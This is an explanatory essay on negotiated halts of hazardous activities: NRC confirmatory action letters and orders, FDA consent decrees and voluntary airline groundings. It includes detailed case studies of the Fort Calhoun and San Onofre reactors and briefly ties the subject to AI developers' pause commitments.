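# Negotiated halts: confirmatory action letters, consent decrees, voluntary groundings and AI pause commitments

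## What a negotiated halt is

A negotiated halt is a stop in a hazardous activity that the operator agrees to, or chooses itself, before a regulator or court orders it. For example, a reactor owner shuts down and promises the government not to restart until it has repaired a cooling system. A drug maker signs an agreement that closes its own factory. An airline finds a cracked part in one aircraft and parks every other aircraft of that type. In an ordered halt, a regulator or court imposes the stop whether or not the operator agrees. The two are hard to distinguish in practice because many agreements have an order in reserve, which is a binding order the regulator could issue if the operator refused to agree or broke its word.

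AI developers have published pause commitments, which are promises to stop or delay training or release if stated conditions arise. Reactor operators, drug makers and airlines make similar promises. How reliable the AI commitments are depends partly on whether companies in those industries keep their promises because they made them, or because someone could have ordered the same stop anyway.

### Three regulators and the orders they can give

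The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors, fuel plants and users of radioactive material in the United States. It can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order. The NRC's *Security Orders and Requirements* describes this authority as broad, covering "any area of licensed activity" where the agency sees a need to protect health, life or property. A licensee (a company that holds an NRC licence) normally has twenty days to answer an order and demand a hearing, but the order can take effect at once if public health or safety requires it. Under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the presiding official may not suspend such an order while the licensee challenges it. A reactor owner who refuses to agree to a halt may therefore gain no extra operating time.

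The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. To stop a drug factory, it ordinarily needs an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The statute in govinfo's *§ 332. Injunction proceedings* gives that power to the federal district courts, and the Department of Justice brings the case on the FDA's behalf. *Deconstructing the Consent Decree*, by Weinman, Oyster and Band, describes these cases as extremely time-consuming to prepare, so an agreement saves the FDA much more work than it saves the NRC, which can issue its own orders.

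The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots. If an aircraft type is dangerous, the FAA can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that binds operators as soon as they receive it and can forbid flight until they correct the unsafe condition.

### Four features

A full description of a halt covers who decided to stop, what record exists, what follows a breach, and who decides on resumption. Resumption often matters more than the decision to stop, though people tend to ask only about the decision. The exit condition is what must be shown, and to whom, before the activity may resume. If a company may restart whenever it likes, it has given up little, even if the shutdown looked dramatic. Having to satisfy a sceptical inspector first may keep it idle for years.

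The NRC uses the confirmatory action letter (CAL), which records what a licensee has agreed to do about a safety concern. The FDA uses the consent decree, an injunction whose terms the parties negotiate and a judge enters as a court order. In a voluntary grounding, an airline decides to stop flying an aircraft type without an order from the FAA.

| | Who decides to stop | What record exists | What follows a breach | Who decides on resumption |
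|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory action letter | The licensee, in agreement with NRC staff | A letter, usually public, that mostly does not bind | A formal notice, a demand for information, or an order making the promises binding | The licensee, unless it has agreed to wait for NRC approval |
| Consent decree | The company, with a judge's approval | A court order | Contempt of court, pre-set damages, or a shutdown by FDA letter | In most decrees the FDA, which must notify the company that it appears to comply |
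| Voluntary grounding | The airline | None, beyond what the airline chooses to publish | Nothing in law, since the airline has promised nobody anything | The airline, unless the FAA has issued an order in the meantime |

A company can agree to a halt willingly and still be strictly bound by it. The consent decree is the most binding of the three instruments, and under it the company cannot decide for itself when to resume. An airline that grounds its own fleet keeps control of every decision, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to.

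### Confirmatory orders, recalls and outages

A confirmatory order is a binding NRC order whose terms the licensee has accepted in advance. It is much like a CAL, with the important difference that only the order is enforceable, as NRC staff state in *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*. A licensee that consents in writing to an order gives up its right to a hearing and to judicial review of whatever it consented to, and the order then has the same force as one issued after a hearing.

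A confirmatory order does not have to stop any activity. In June 2024 the NRC issued one to Curium, a maker of medical isotopes, after a shipping cask left a shielded cell with a highly contaminated component inside and spread contamination across the site. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for that year, Curium agreed in mediation to make wide-ranging corrections to its programmes and procedures, and in return the NRC did not cite the ten apparent violations or seek a penalty. A confirmatory order that did include a stop would count as a negotiated halt, with a record nearly as firm as that of a consent decree.

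A recall applies to goods that have already left the factory. The FDA says voluntary recalls are typically the quickest way to get defective or harmful products off the market, but a company can recall last month's tablets while the production line keeps running. A recall and a halt can follow one another. One situation in which the FDA usually favours an injunction, according to Weinman and colleagues, is when a firm holds large amounts of violative product and has refused a voluntary recall or carried out a "significantly inadequate" one.

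An ordinary outage differs from a negotiated halt. American reactors shut down every eighteen to twenty-four months to refuel. The owner picks the dates long in advance and restarts when the work is done, and no particular doubt about safety prompts the shutdown. The NRC (2026) keeps separate chapters in its Inspection Manual for extended shutdowns with and without performance concerns. An outage can become a negotiated halt, however. If inspectors find an unexpected defect during refuelling and the owner promises not to restart until the NRC is satisfied, the reactor is still shut down, but its owner is no longer free to start it.

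### Two hard cases

Suppose NRC staff have a shutdown order ready for signature, and the licensee's lawyers know it. An hour before the signing, the licensee agrees to shut down, and the staff send a confirmatory action letter instead of issuing the order.

This is a negotiated halt, although it is close to an ordered one in terms of who decided to stop. The order would have been legally binding, and breaking it would have been a violation. The NRC said in an edition of its Enforcement Manual, since replaced by a July 2026 revision, that CAL commitments are not legally binding apart from certain reporting duties. The order would also have told other people it might harm that they could request a hearing, which a CAL does not offer. Classifying this halt as ordered would hide the fact that the licensee got a less binding instrument by giving in, while the public lost the chance to request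 a hearing. The licensee's agreement was still about as far from a free choice as a negotiated halt allows.

Suppose an airline's engineers find a cracked bracket, and management grounds every aircraft of that type in its fleet without speaking to the FAA, beyond filing any routine defect reports the rules require. The word "negotiated" fits this case poorly, because the airline didn't negotiate with anyone. The case still belongs here because the definition covers stops that the operator chooses itself, and because the practical result is the same, in that a hazard has ceased without an official having to order it.

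This airline differs from one that merely has idle aircraft because it stopped over an unresolved safety concern and has some condition in mind for flying again, even if only its own engineers know what it is. Outsiders cannot know the reason or the condition unless the airline publishes them. If the FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive on the Saturday, the grounding becomes an ordered halt from that moment, whatever the airline would have done on its own.

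### When "voluntary" is a fair word

When regulators such as the NRC and the FDA call a halt "voluntary", they mean little more than that no order exists yet. The NRC's Enforcement Policy has long defined a CAL as recording a "voluntary agreement", but its Enforcement Manual reserved these letters for issues so significant that, if the licensee did not agree, staff "would likely proceed to issue an order". Similarly, before the FDA orders a cosmetics recall, it must determine that the legal criteria for a mandatory recall are met, according to the law firm Venable's *FDA's New Mandatory Cosmetics Recall Guidance* (2025). It then writes to the company and offers it the chance to stop distribution and recall the product voluntarily.

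It is more helpful to use "voluntary" more strictly, for a halt where the operator could lawfully have continued and had no good reason to expect an order soon. A halt can still be voluntary if customers, insurers or the company's own pilots pressed for it, since that kind of pressure affects every business decision. It is not voluntary if an order was already awaiting signature. Halts between these cases are more accurately called "agreed".

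A company that signs a consent decree agrees to its terms, but seldom voluntarily, much as a defendant accepts a plea bargain. Weinman and colleagues call the decree "effectively a pre-negotiated injunction" and note that the FDA treats many of its terms as non-negotiable. The company can bargain over which sites and products the decree covers, which executives it names, and the size of the damages. If it refuses to sign, it must fight a case it will probably lose. Weinman and colleagues found 93 injunction cases between January 2013 and mid-November 2020. The government had obtained a decree or other permanent injunction in 86 of them, and five of the remaining seven were still in court.

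"Voluntary grounding" is the established name for any grounding that an airline decides on without an FAA order, so some voluntary groundings will fail the stricter test. It is difficult to tell which ones, because the answer depends on what the company knew about the regulator's intentions, and companies and regulators rarely publish that. The nuclear record is somewhat better because the NRC requires each CAL to state when its staff and the licensee talked and who took part, but those details don't show whether anyone had already drafted an order.

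### Do most halts come by agreement?

Most real halts may well come by agreement rather than by order, but the published numbers are not enough to show whether they do.

In 2024 the NRC took 73 escalated enforcement actions, its category for the more serious cases. Of these, 68 were notices of violation, 14 of them with proposed fines. The other five were orders: three confirmatory orders, one barring someone from licensed work and one imposing a fine. None suspended a licence over the holder's objection. For 2025, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) gives 71 actions, of which 56 were notices without a fine and 12 were notices with one. The other three were presumably orders, and the NRC did issue a confirmatory order to the Quad Cities nuclear plant that July.

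So nuclear halts ordered against the licensee's will look very rare. But these totals omit agreed halts, because the NRC classes CALs as administrative actions and does not count them as escalated enforcement. Testing the claim would require comparing the number of CALs in which a licensee agreed to suspend operations, over ten years or so, with the number of suspension orders from the same years. Counting all CALs would not work, since a letter can also confirm a staff training programme or an outside audit. The NRC gives every letter a tracking number, so somebody could make this comparison.

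Any analysis of confirmatory action letters (CALs) would have to allow for a change in what the letters are for. NRC staff proposed replacing "significant" concerns with "specific concerns" in the policy's definition of a CAL, partly because inspectors were already using the letters for improvement plans that mostly covered less serious matters. The NRC (2026) put a revised policy into force on 27 February, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) confirms that the definition changed. The looser the definition in use, the less safe it is to assume that any given letter was backed by the threat of an order.

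Counting the FDA's negotiated halts would mean sorting the 86 successful cases by whether the company consented or a judge decided a contested case, and then by whether production stopped. Weinman and colleagues report that settlement remains the most common outcome, but they do not give the split. A full count would also include companies that closed a production line after a warning letter without going to court, and nobody appears to keep a list of those. The gap is worse in aviation. The FAA publishes its directives, but an airline that grounds a few aircraft for a week without announcing it may leave no public record, so any count from public sources will understate the number of halts that airlines chose.

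Even a good count would need careful interpretation, because the NRC instructs its staff to use an order instead of a CAL when the licensee clearly will not agree, its integrity is in doubt, or it may not keep its word. A high share of agreed halts would therefore partly reflect how staff sort cases, and would be weak evidence of how well agreement works with a reluctant company. The count should also separate halts agreed when an order was imminent from halts that nobody was about to impose. If nearly all agreed halts were of the first kind, the claim that most halts come by agreement would be true, but it would offer little support for relying on promises where no regulator can issue an order.

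## A promise recorded by the regulator, the NRC's confirmatory action letter

Before the NRC issues a confirmatory action letter, the licensee tells NRC staff, by telephone or in a meeting, what it will do about a safety problem. The staff then write down the terms and send them back to the licensee.

With a confirmatory action letter, the NRC relies on the licensee's promise and on its own power to issue an order later, so the outcome depends heavily on how carefully staff decide which problems and licensees suit a letter.

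### From the first call to the closing letter

The NRC's handbook for enforcement staff, the Enforcement Manual, sets out the procedure. Under the edition issued in October 2024 and replaced in July 2026, staff first consider how serious the concern is. They need a sound technical or regulatory basis for any action they want taken, and the letter must serve to remove "significant concerns" about health and safety, the environment, or safeguards (the protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage).

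Under the NRC's refusal test, an issue is significant if staff would probably issue an order should the licensee refuse to act. Suppose a clinic keeps radioactive sources behind a broken lock. If staff would respond to a refusal by dropping the matter or issuing an ordinary citation, they should not send a CAL. If they would suspend the clinic's licence, a CAL is suitable because it can get the same result with less work. The rule discourages inspectors from collecting promises that the agency could not have compelled. It also lets a licensee offered a CAL guess that refusing would lead to an order.

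The licensee must then agree to each action, and the NRC acknowledges that reaching agreement "may, at times, require some negotiation". Some licensees submit their own plan first. Staff can accept it with a brief CAL, but they should not do this routinely, and the concern must still be serious enough to justify a CAL.

The Manual gives nine examples of actions that a CAL can confirm. Two concern a halt: a voluntary, temporary suspension of licensed activities, and an agreement to get NRC approval before resuming them. These are separate promises, so anyone using a CAL to judge how firm a halt is should check whether it includes the second.

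A CAL can also help a licensee avoid a halt. A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications for what operators must do, and how soon, when equipment is out of order. The licence of a hospital or an industrial radiographer may forbid a condition without specifying how to correct it or by when. The NRC can then use a CAL to confirm temporary precautions that keep the work safe, and so may not have to suspend the work immediately.

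Once the two sides agree, staff write the letter. It describes the concern and how and when it came to light. It also gives the date of the conversation, the main participants, and whether they spoke by telephone or in person. These details are useful if the participants later disagree, because until the letter arrives the agreement may exist only in their memories and notes. The letter then lists the agreed actions, with completion dates where appropriate.

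The licensee must write to the NRC before changing or dropping a commitment. The letter ends with warnings that the NRC may still issue an order and may still take action over any violations that led to it.

When the licensee reports that it has finished the work, every NRC office that helped to develop the CAL must review the information and agree to close the CAL. Staff decide case by case whether they need to inspect the work first. The office that issued the letter then closes it in writing. The office can telephone the licensee beforehand, and that call may be enough to permit a restart, just as a call can be enough to begin a halt.

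Closing a CAL does not amend the licence. Any step towards restart that would amount to an amendment has to go through a separate procedure. This distinction was central to the dispute over the San Onofre plant in California.

### Who signs, and how fast

The regional administrator signs a CAL issued by one of the NRC's regional offices, and the director of the relevant programme office signs one issued by headquarters. If the recipient runs an operating reactor, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation or a delegate must also concur, and the head of the security office must concur in any letter with security provisions. The region consults its own enforcement staff, its lawyers "as needed", and the Office of Enforcement at headquarters, whose concurrence it does not need.

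An order needs more people to agree. The regional office, the programme office, the general counsel's office and the Office of Enforcement must coordinate on it. The director of enforcement can sign most orders, but not when the director disagrees with the regional administrator or the head of a programme office. The director must consult a deputy executive director when a case raises new issues or substantial legal ones, and cannot delegate the signing of an order that takes effect immediately unless the recipient has consented to it.

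So a CAL ought to be quicker. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* (2012) records the agency's view that the letters are valuable for "obtaining timely confirmation" of an agreement, but the audit did not time any letters or compare them with orders. The demand for information, a formal question to a licensee that always needs headquarters approval, gives one indication of how long headquarters review can take. The technical office gets ten working days to comment on a draft, and the lawyers get another ten if the Office of Enforcement asks them to review it.

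In a real emergency the gap is likely to be much smaller, since the NRC tells its offices to give orders priority and can make them effective immediately. The time spent on paperwork also matters less for a halt, because a reactor licensee that agrees by telephone to shut down can start before anyone has drafted a letter. The speed of a CAL halt depends mostly on the licensee's willingness to act on the call, and a licensee that wants to argue can use up the time saved by needing fewer signatures.

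### What binds and what does not

If a reactor owner promises in a CAL to keep the reactor shut down until it has replaced a pump, and then restarts with the old one, the broken promise is not in itself a violation of law. The restart may still be illegal for another reason, because staff can use a CAL to confirm that a licensee will follow rules that bind it with or without the letter.

The reporting duties do bind. They rest on section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, the main statute behind the NRC's licensing powers, and on the regulations that implement it. According to the NRC, a licensee must notify the agency in these cases:

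- its understanding of its commitments differs from the text of the CAL;
- it cannot meet the schedule for its corrective actions;
- it has completed the corrective actions.

The NRC may treat a failure to report like a breach of any other legally binding requirement.

An owner that abandons the pump replacement without telling the NRC may therefore well commit a violation, while an owner that first writes to say it has changed its mind apparently does nothing illegal under the CAL. But the letter gives the NRC a chance to issue an order before the reactor starts. The early warning from these reporting duties is more useful to the NRC than it would be to a regulator that couldn't issue orders.

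If a licensee breaks a commitment, the NRC may issue a notice of deviation, its mildest response. This is a written statement that the licensee failed to do something it had promised but was not legally obliged to do. The NRC normally attaches the notice to an inspection report and asks for the reasons, the remedy and a completion date. It can also issue an order that turns the commitments into requirements, or send a demand for information. The licensee must answer a demand under oath, within twenty days unless the NRC sets another deadline, and explain why the agency should still have confidence in it. Staff should send a demand only when a poor answer would probably lead to an order or other enforcement action.

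The NRC Office of the Inspector General understood the 2012 guidance to mean that the agency would probably respond to a broken commitment with a severe sanction such as an order. Under the softer 2024 wording, a breach "may result in an order" if it leaves the NRC without reasonable assurance that it can rely on the licensee. Neither description includes a count of broken commitments, so there is no compliance rate to show whether the softer approach is enough.

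A CAL also gives a licensee facing a long repair some protection while it works. If the licensee has taken temporary precautions that the NRC accepted, and it keeps its commitments, the NRC would not normally take further enforcement action over a violation that continues after the letter. The NRC can still cite the licensee for the violations that prompted the letter.

### When staff should use an order

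The NRC tells staff to issue an order in cases of refusal, doubtful integrity or "some likelihood" of a broken commitment, and also when they have concluded that a CAL will not achieve what they want. More generally, staff should consider an order whenever they need a legally binding requirement.

Together with the refusal test, these instructions leave a fairly narrow role for the CAL. It fits only when the problem is serious enough to justify an order but the licensee can be trusted to keep its promise without one. "Some likelihood" of a broken promise is a low threshold, and staff who applied it strictly would send few letters to companies with poor records. But staff who judged a licensee unreliable would then have to do the extra work of preparing an order, which gives them a reason to be generous.

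Staff may never use a CAL to bar a person from licensed work or to restrict what that person may do. The NRC reasons that such a step affects the person's rights, so the person should have the chance for a hearing.

The NRC can order a halt outright if the danger is serious enough. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, NRC Chairman Wright voted for a policy text that describes two such cases. In one, a violation is so serious that the public no longer has adequate protection. In the other, the licensee's controls have failed so badly that the NRC doubts its ability to provide that protection. In either case, the agency may demand immediate action, "up to and including a shutdown". A licensee discussing a CAL in these circumstances has little chance of continuing to operate, so it is deciding how to stop.

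### The confirmatory order

A confirmatory order is suitable when NRC staff want a binding requirement and the licensee is willing to accept one. The NRC can also issue confirmatory orders to individuals, who generally cannot receive a CAL.

Many of these orders result from mediation, which is voluntary for both the NRC and the licensee. Either can withdraw at any time. The talks are confidential, but the NRC normally publishes the resulting order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and issues a press release. It makes CALs public where possible but does not routinely announce them.

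The NRC asks for more in mediation than it would get from ordinary enforcement, because it is usually giving something up, such as a citation or a fine, as it did with Curium. If the problem arose at one reactor, for example, it may want the company to make changes at every reactor it owns. When staff wrote this expectation into their proposed policy, a commenter objected that the aim should be the best-balanced set of corrective actions, without presuming that more were better. Staff answered that "best-balanced" was very subjective and kept their wording. A company that faces a halt either way may therefore have to make wider promises under a confirmatory order than under a CAL, in exchange for a smaller penalty.

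| | Confirmatory action letter | Confirmatory order | Order without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the licensee have to agree? | Yes | Yes, before the NRC issues it | No |
| Who signs? | A regional administrator or programme office director | The director of enforcement, who can delegate | The director of enforcement or a more senior official, if it takes effect at once |
| What binds? | Only the reporting duties | All the terms | All the terms |
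| Can the licensee demand a hearing? | No | No, it gives up that right by consenting | Yes |
| Can it restrict an individual's work? | No | Yes | Yes |

Consent makes an order easier to issue as well as harder to challenge. The director of enforcement may let a subordinate sign an immediately effective order if it is confirmatory. This reduces the CAL's speed advantage, although the parties still have to negotiate legal terms, and mediation can take longer than agreeing on a CAL by telephone.

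### The definition since February 2026

Besides the use of CALs for improvement plans, the NRC staff had two reasons for replacing "significant" concerns with "specific" ones in the definition. They thought a CAL should not require significant concerns when a confirmatory order, the stronger instrument, did not. They also thought the word was confusing, because the Enforcement Policy uses "significant" to describe violations at severity level II, the second most serious grade, and a CAL involves no finding about a violation.

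The amendment was slow to take effect. The NRC invited public comments on the whole policy revision in December 2020 and received none on this point. In January 2024, the agency's executive director asked the commissioners to approve the revision (Dorman, 2024, *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*). They approved it, subject to edits, in November 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), and the revised policy took effect in February 2026.

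The looser definition may leave more letters not backed by an order, but it probably matters little for halts. A problem that leads a company to shut down a reactor and wait for permission to restart it would meet either definition.

### From Immediate Action Letters to the 2012 audit

The letters date from 1974, the year of the statute that created the NRC. They were called Immediate Action Letters until 1982, when the NRC renamed them confirmatory action letters. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency used them from the beginning to confirm commitments and to document cases in which the recipient voluntarily agreed to stop operating until it had evaluated and corrected the problem.

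Thirty years later the Inspector General examined how well the NRC was running the system. From May to November 2011, auditors at headquarters compared the sets of guidance, interviewed staff from project managers up to a deputy executive director, and reviewed the CALs issued between January 2000 and April 2011. The agency issued about 195 in that period, or about 17 a year. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation issued the most, followed by Region I, one of the agency's four regional offices.

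The auditors found that several letters to reactor licensees lacked the required concurrence of the reactor office, and that several security-related letters lacked the security office's. The audit gives no exact number for either. The Manual at the time also required each office to keep a list showing how many CALs it had issued, to whom and why, and when the recipient had completed or would complete its corrective actions. None of the offices had an adequate list, and some did not track their letters at all. Some officials said they issued too few letters to need a system, and others thought another office was tracking them.

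Some offices relied on the NRC's general document library, where staff had filed CALs as "letter", "inspection report" or "CAL". At least one of these offices missed some of its own letters when the auditors asked for them. Across the agency, the auditors found more CALs than the offices had reported. Some letters shared a number, and closure letters were hard to find.

Because of these record-keeping failures, the NRC could not readily tell whether licensees had kept their promises, though the failures don't show that licensees broke them. This is less worrying for a reactor shutdown, since inspectors are unlikely to lose track of whether a power reactor is running. But a promise to retrain guards or revise a procedure could easily lapse without anyone noticing, as could a smaller halt, such as a clinic's agreement to stop using one radioactive source.

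The Office of Enforcement had found similar problems in its own 2004 audit. It had no clear authority over the other offices, so it could not get them to change, and by 2011 it had forgotten the audit.

The Inspector General made four recommendations: put one office in charge, make the guidance consistent, audit the letters periodically, and track them all in a single system. NRC management agreed, and by October 2024 the NRC had written all four into the Manual. The Office of Enforcement was now the central control point, responsible for periodic audits, and each CAL got a number in the agency's enforcement tracking system. In 2012 three NRC documents had described differently who could receive a CAL, and none clearly covered a real estate company that had received one after someone found unlicensed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a building. The 2024 text is clearer and covers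 unlicensed companies and people under the NRC's jurisdiction.

These are sensible fixes, but the old Manual also required tracking lists, and the offices did not keep them properly. The results of the new periodic audits would be better evidence that the system works than the requirement to hold audits.

### How many of the letters stopped anything

The NRC Office of the Inspector General counted the letters but did not sort them by whether the recipient had stopped work. Its examples of the letters' subjects include inattentive security guards at a power reactor, unexpectedly high radiation doses at a research reactor, a medical licensee with a broken lock and no radiation safety officer, and a fuel plant with enriched uranium in an unacceptable arrangement. Some of these problems could have led to a pause in operations, though the inattentive guards probably did not, since the plant could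 replace them.

The total does give a rough upper limit of about 17 agreed halts a year across all reactors, fuel plants, hospitals and other users of nuclear material, if every letter recorded a halt. The true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower. The audit doesn't count the orders that suspended operations in the same years, so it can't show how often the NRC got a halt by letter and how often by order.

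Fort Calhoun, a single-reactor plant on the Missouri River north of Omaha, Nebraska, did stay shut under a CAL. Its owner, the Omaha Public Power District, shut it down in April 2011 for ordinary refuelling, which normally takes weeks. That June the river flooded, and a fire broke out in the plant's electrical equipment. In September the NRC issued a CAL recording the utility's commitments to check and repair the plant before restarting it.

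The utility then discovered that it had much more to fix than flood damage. In December 2011 the NRC moved Fort Calhoun into its special oversight process for plants in long shutdowns with performance problems, and it later revised the CAL to tie the restart to a broader checklist. The NRC could add terms without starting a new legal proceeding, as long as the utility agreed. The utility had little reason to refuse, because it could not safely run the reactor and the NRC could issue an order if it did not agree.

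The NRC agreed to a restart in December 2013, and the reactor started up that month, about thirty-two months after it had shut down to refuel. The agency issued another CAL recording what the utility had promised to do after the restart.

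## When an agreed restart needs a public hearing, the San Onofre case

The utility and the NRC settled the terms of Fort Calhoun's restart between themselves, but at San Onofre, a two-reactor plant near San Clemente, California, the environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the public had a right to a hearing before a restart. A panel of NRC judges agreed in May 2013, and less than four weeks later the plant's owner gave up on restarting the reactors.

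### New steam generators and a leak

Southern California Edison, the utility that ran San Onofre, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in 2009 and 2010 and those in Unit 3 the following winter. A steam generator is a heat exchanger full of U-shaped tubes. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows inside the tubes and boils the clean water around them, and the steam drives a turbine. The tubes are also an important safety barrier, because radioactive water can escape into the steam if one breaks.

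The old generators had lasted about twenty-eight years. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new ones, which had different supports and 9,727 tubes each, 377 more than the old ones. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a reactor owner make changes without a licence amendment if the owner judges that they meet certain safety criteria. Edison decided that the new generators were a like-for-like replacement and did not seek an amendment for the design differences.

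On 31 January 2012, radiation alarms alerted the operators of Unit 3 to a tube leaking about 82 gallons a day, and they shut the reactor down, as plant procedures required. Unit 2 had been shut down since 9 January for refuelling and inspection. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), Edison found that tubes in Unit 3 had been rubbing against each other. In each of the unit's two generators, more than 100 tubes had lost at least 35% of their wall thickness, the point at which the licence required Edison to plug them. Eight tubes failed a pressure test.

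Edison blamed fluid elastic instability, in which fast-flowing steam makes loosely held tubes vibrate more and more widely until they hit their neighbours. The company acknowledged that this had never before caused tubes to wear against each other in a generator of this kind.

### The letter of 27 March 2012

Edison sent the NRC its plan for returning the reactors to service on 23 March. Three days later Elmo Collins, the NRC's regional administrator, confirmed the commitments by telephone with Edison's chief nuclear officer. The other NRC officials whose approval was needed, including the head of the reactor office, approved the letter the same day, and Collins signed it on 27 March. That was four days after Edison sent its plan, which is quick, though there was no emergency because both reactors were already shut down.

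Under the NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012), Edison had to determine why the tubes were wearing, act to prevent further damage, set inspections or operating limits for each reactor, and explain in writing why each would run safely. Neither reactor could restart until NRC staff had reviewed this work and concluded in writing that both "can be operated without undue risk to public health and safety".

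The letter took away Edison's freedom to decide when to restart the reactors, though it hadn't shut either one down. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought this a real improvement on recent practice. In its letter to Collins, *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012), the group noted that less than a year earlier another NRC region had let the Davis-Besse plant restart after finding unexpected degradation, weeks before accepting the report on the cause.

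### The plan to run Unit 2 at 70% power

In October 2012 Edison asked to restart Unit 2 alone. Inspectors had found only one pair of tubes there that had worn against each other, and Edison attributed the difference from Unit 3 to small manufacturing variations. It had plugged about 3% of the tubes in each of the unit's generators, many of them as a precaution. It proposed to keep the reactor at or below 70% power and to shut it down for another inspection within 150 days of operation.

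The case for 70% power was that steam is wetter at lower power, and wetter steam damps the vibration of the tubes. Edison calculated that at 70% the steam would be about as wet as in other plants' generators that had not suffered from the instability. In a later assessment, Edison could guarantee the tubes at full power for only another eleven months.

The 70% limit was only a promise, since Unit 2's licence still allowed full power. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked what would legally prevent Edison from going to 75%, 85% or 100%, and said the NRC had sanctions for broken regulations "but nothing for broken promises". That slightly overstates the problem, since the NRC could respond to a breach with an order, but the order might have come only after the reactor had exceeded the limit. The group wanted the NRC to put the power limit and the inspection date into an order before any restart.

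### The argument for a hearing

Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC in June 2012, before Edison published its restart plan. The group developed the argument in the opening brief it filed in January 2013. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone whose interests a licence amendment may affect to request a hearing on it.
2. An NRC decision can amend a licence in substance even if the agency calls it something else. Lawyers call this a de facto amendment.
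3. Closing the CAL on Edison's terms would let Unit 2 run in a way that its licence did not cover.
4. The CAL process was therefore a licence amendment proceeding, and the public was entitled to a hearing before the restart.

The first premise comes directly from the statute. The group could support the second with court decisions. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court held that the NRC had in effect amended a licence by letting an owner dismantle major parts of its plant, which the original licence did not authorise. The NRC itself had reduced the case law to a test of whether its approval gave the licensee greater operating authority or otherwise changed the original terms of the licence.

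The dispute was almost entirely over the third premise. Friends of the Earth argued that the original safety review had never considered running the reactor with generators so badly worn, and that nobody yet knew what feature of the design had caused the vibration. The group cited a study by Daniel Hirsch and Dorah Shuey of American plants with replacement steam generators. At the median plant, 4 tubes showed wear after the first operating cycle and none had been plugged. At Unit 2, 1,595 tubes showed wear and 510 had been plugged. The plugging figure partly reflects Edison's caution, but the wear figure is hard to dismiss. The group conceded that worn tubes are not the same as ruptured ones, but said that they increased the risk and that this was enough to require a formal review.

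The group asked the judges only to decide what procedure the NRC had to follow, not whether the restart plan was safe.

The NRC's five commissioners divided the petition in an order of 8 November 2012, CLI-12-20. They sent the question about the CAL to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of NRC administrative judges. They referred the claim that Edison had needed an amendment for the replacement generators to the NRC's senior manager as a request for enforcement. They also refused to block a restart or hold a discretionary hearing, but left the group free to ask again.

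### What Edison and the NRC staff replied

Edison and the NRC staff both wanted the board to consider only the letter of 27 March. Read alone, the letter amended nothing, since it authorised no operation. The staff added that any amendment the restart needed would go through the usual separate procedure.

Edison also denied that its plan met the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 for requiring a license amendment. It read the relevant criterion as applying only when an owner departed from a method of evaluation described in the plant's safety analysis. In its view, an owner could change the inputs to a method, or change a method that the analysis did not describe, without an amendment.

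Finally, Edison argued on policy grounds that licensees would be less willing to agree to a CAL if doing so could expose them to a public hearing, and that the NRC would then lose a useful tool.

Meanwhile the staff, in its own review, had asked how Unit 2 could comply with its licence if limited to 70% power, because the licence required the tubes to remain sound across the full range of normal operation. That question led Edison, without a hearing, to apply in April 2013 for an amendment that would make the 70% limit binding by writing it into the licence for the next fuel cycle.

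### The ruling of 13 May 2013

In LBP-13-07, the board's three judges ruled for Friends of the Earth. They agreed with the staff that the letter was not an amendment in itself. But under the NRC's Enforcement Manual a CAL was a process, and the Commission had referred a claim about that whole process. The judges therefore looked beyond the letter and concluded that accepting Edison's plan and closing the CAL would be a de facto amendment. They gave three independent reasons.

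One was the licence condition the staff had already noticed. Edison could not show that the tubes would stay sound up to 100% power, so a restart limited to 70% would depart from the licence. The staff's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that even lowering a reactor's maximum power would take a licence amendment.

The judges also held that the new generators fell outside the scope of the licence. The licence's safety analysis assumed that the design had ruled out this kind of vibration, but that assumption had proved wrong at Unit 3, whose new generators had the same design as Unit 2's.

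Finally, the judges treated the restart as an experiment. Edison had a theory that lower power would prevent the wear, but little experience to support it. It proposed to run the reactor for a period short enough that the tubes would probably survive even if the theory was wrong, and then shut it down to inspect them. The judges said that such an experiment required a license amendment under 10 CFR 50.59.

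The licence condition is the strongest of the judges' three reasons, since Edison had already applied for an amendment to deal with it. The reason about scope is easier to dispute, because on a broad reading almost any part that fails in an unforeseen way could put a reactor outside its licence. The judges held that Edison's pending application would satisfy only their first reason, so it did not end the case.

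In their *Motion to Vacate the Licensing Board's Full Initial Decision, LBP-13-07* (2013), NRC staff objected mainly that the board had judged a restart they had not approved and might never approve, whereas tribunals in earlier cases had considered what the NRC had actually done. The objection is somewhat persuasive as a reading of precedent, but as the judges pointed out, the right to a hearing would mean little if people could claim it only after the staff had authorised the restart.

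The ruling found that the public was entitled to request a hearing on whether Unit 2 could run safely at 70% power, but no hearing took place. It did not find that running the unit at that level was unsafe.

### Closure

The NRC staff planned to appeal to the Commission on 7 June, the deadline. That morning Edison told the NRC that it would not restart either reactor. Edison removed the fuel over the next few weeks, and the NRC closed the CAL on 1 August 2013, after sixteen months. Edison had kept its promise not to restart without permission, but the NRC never granted or refused that permission.

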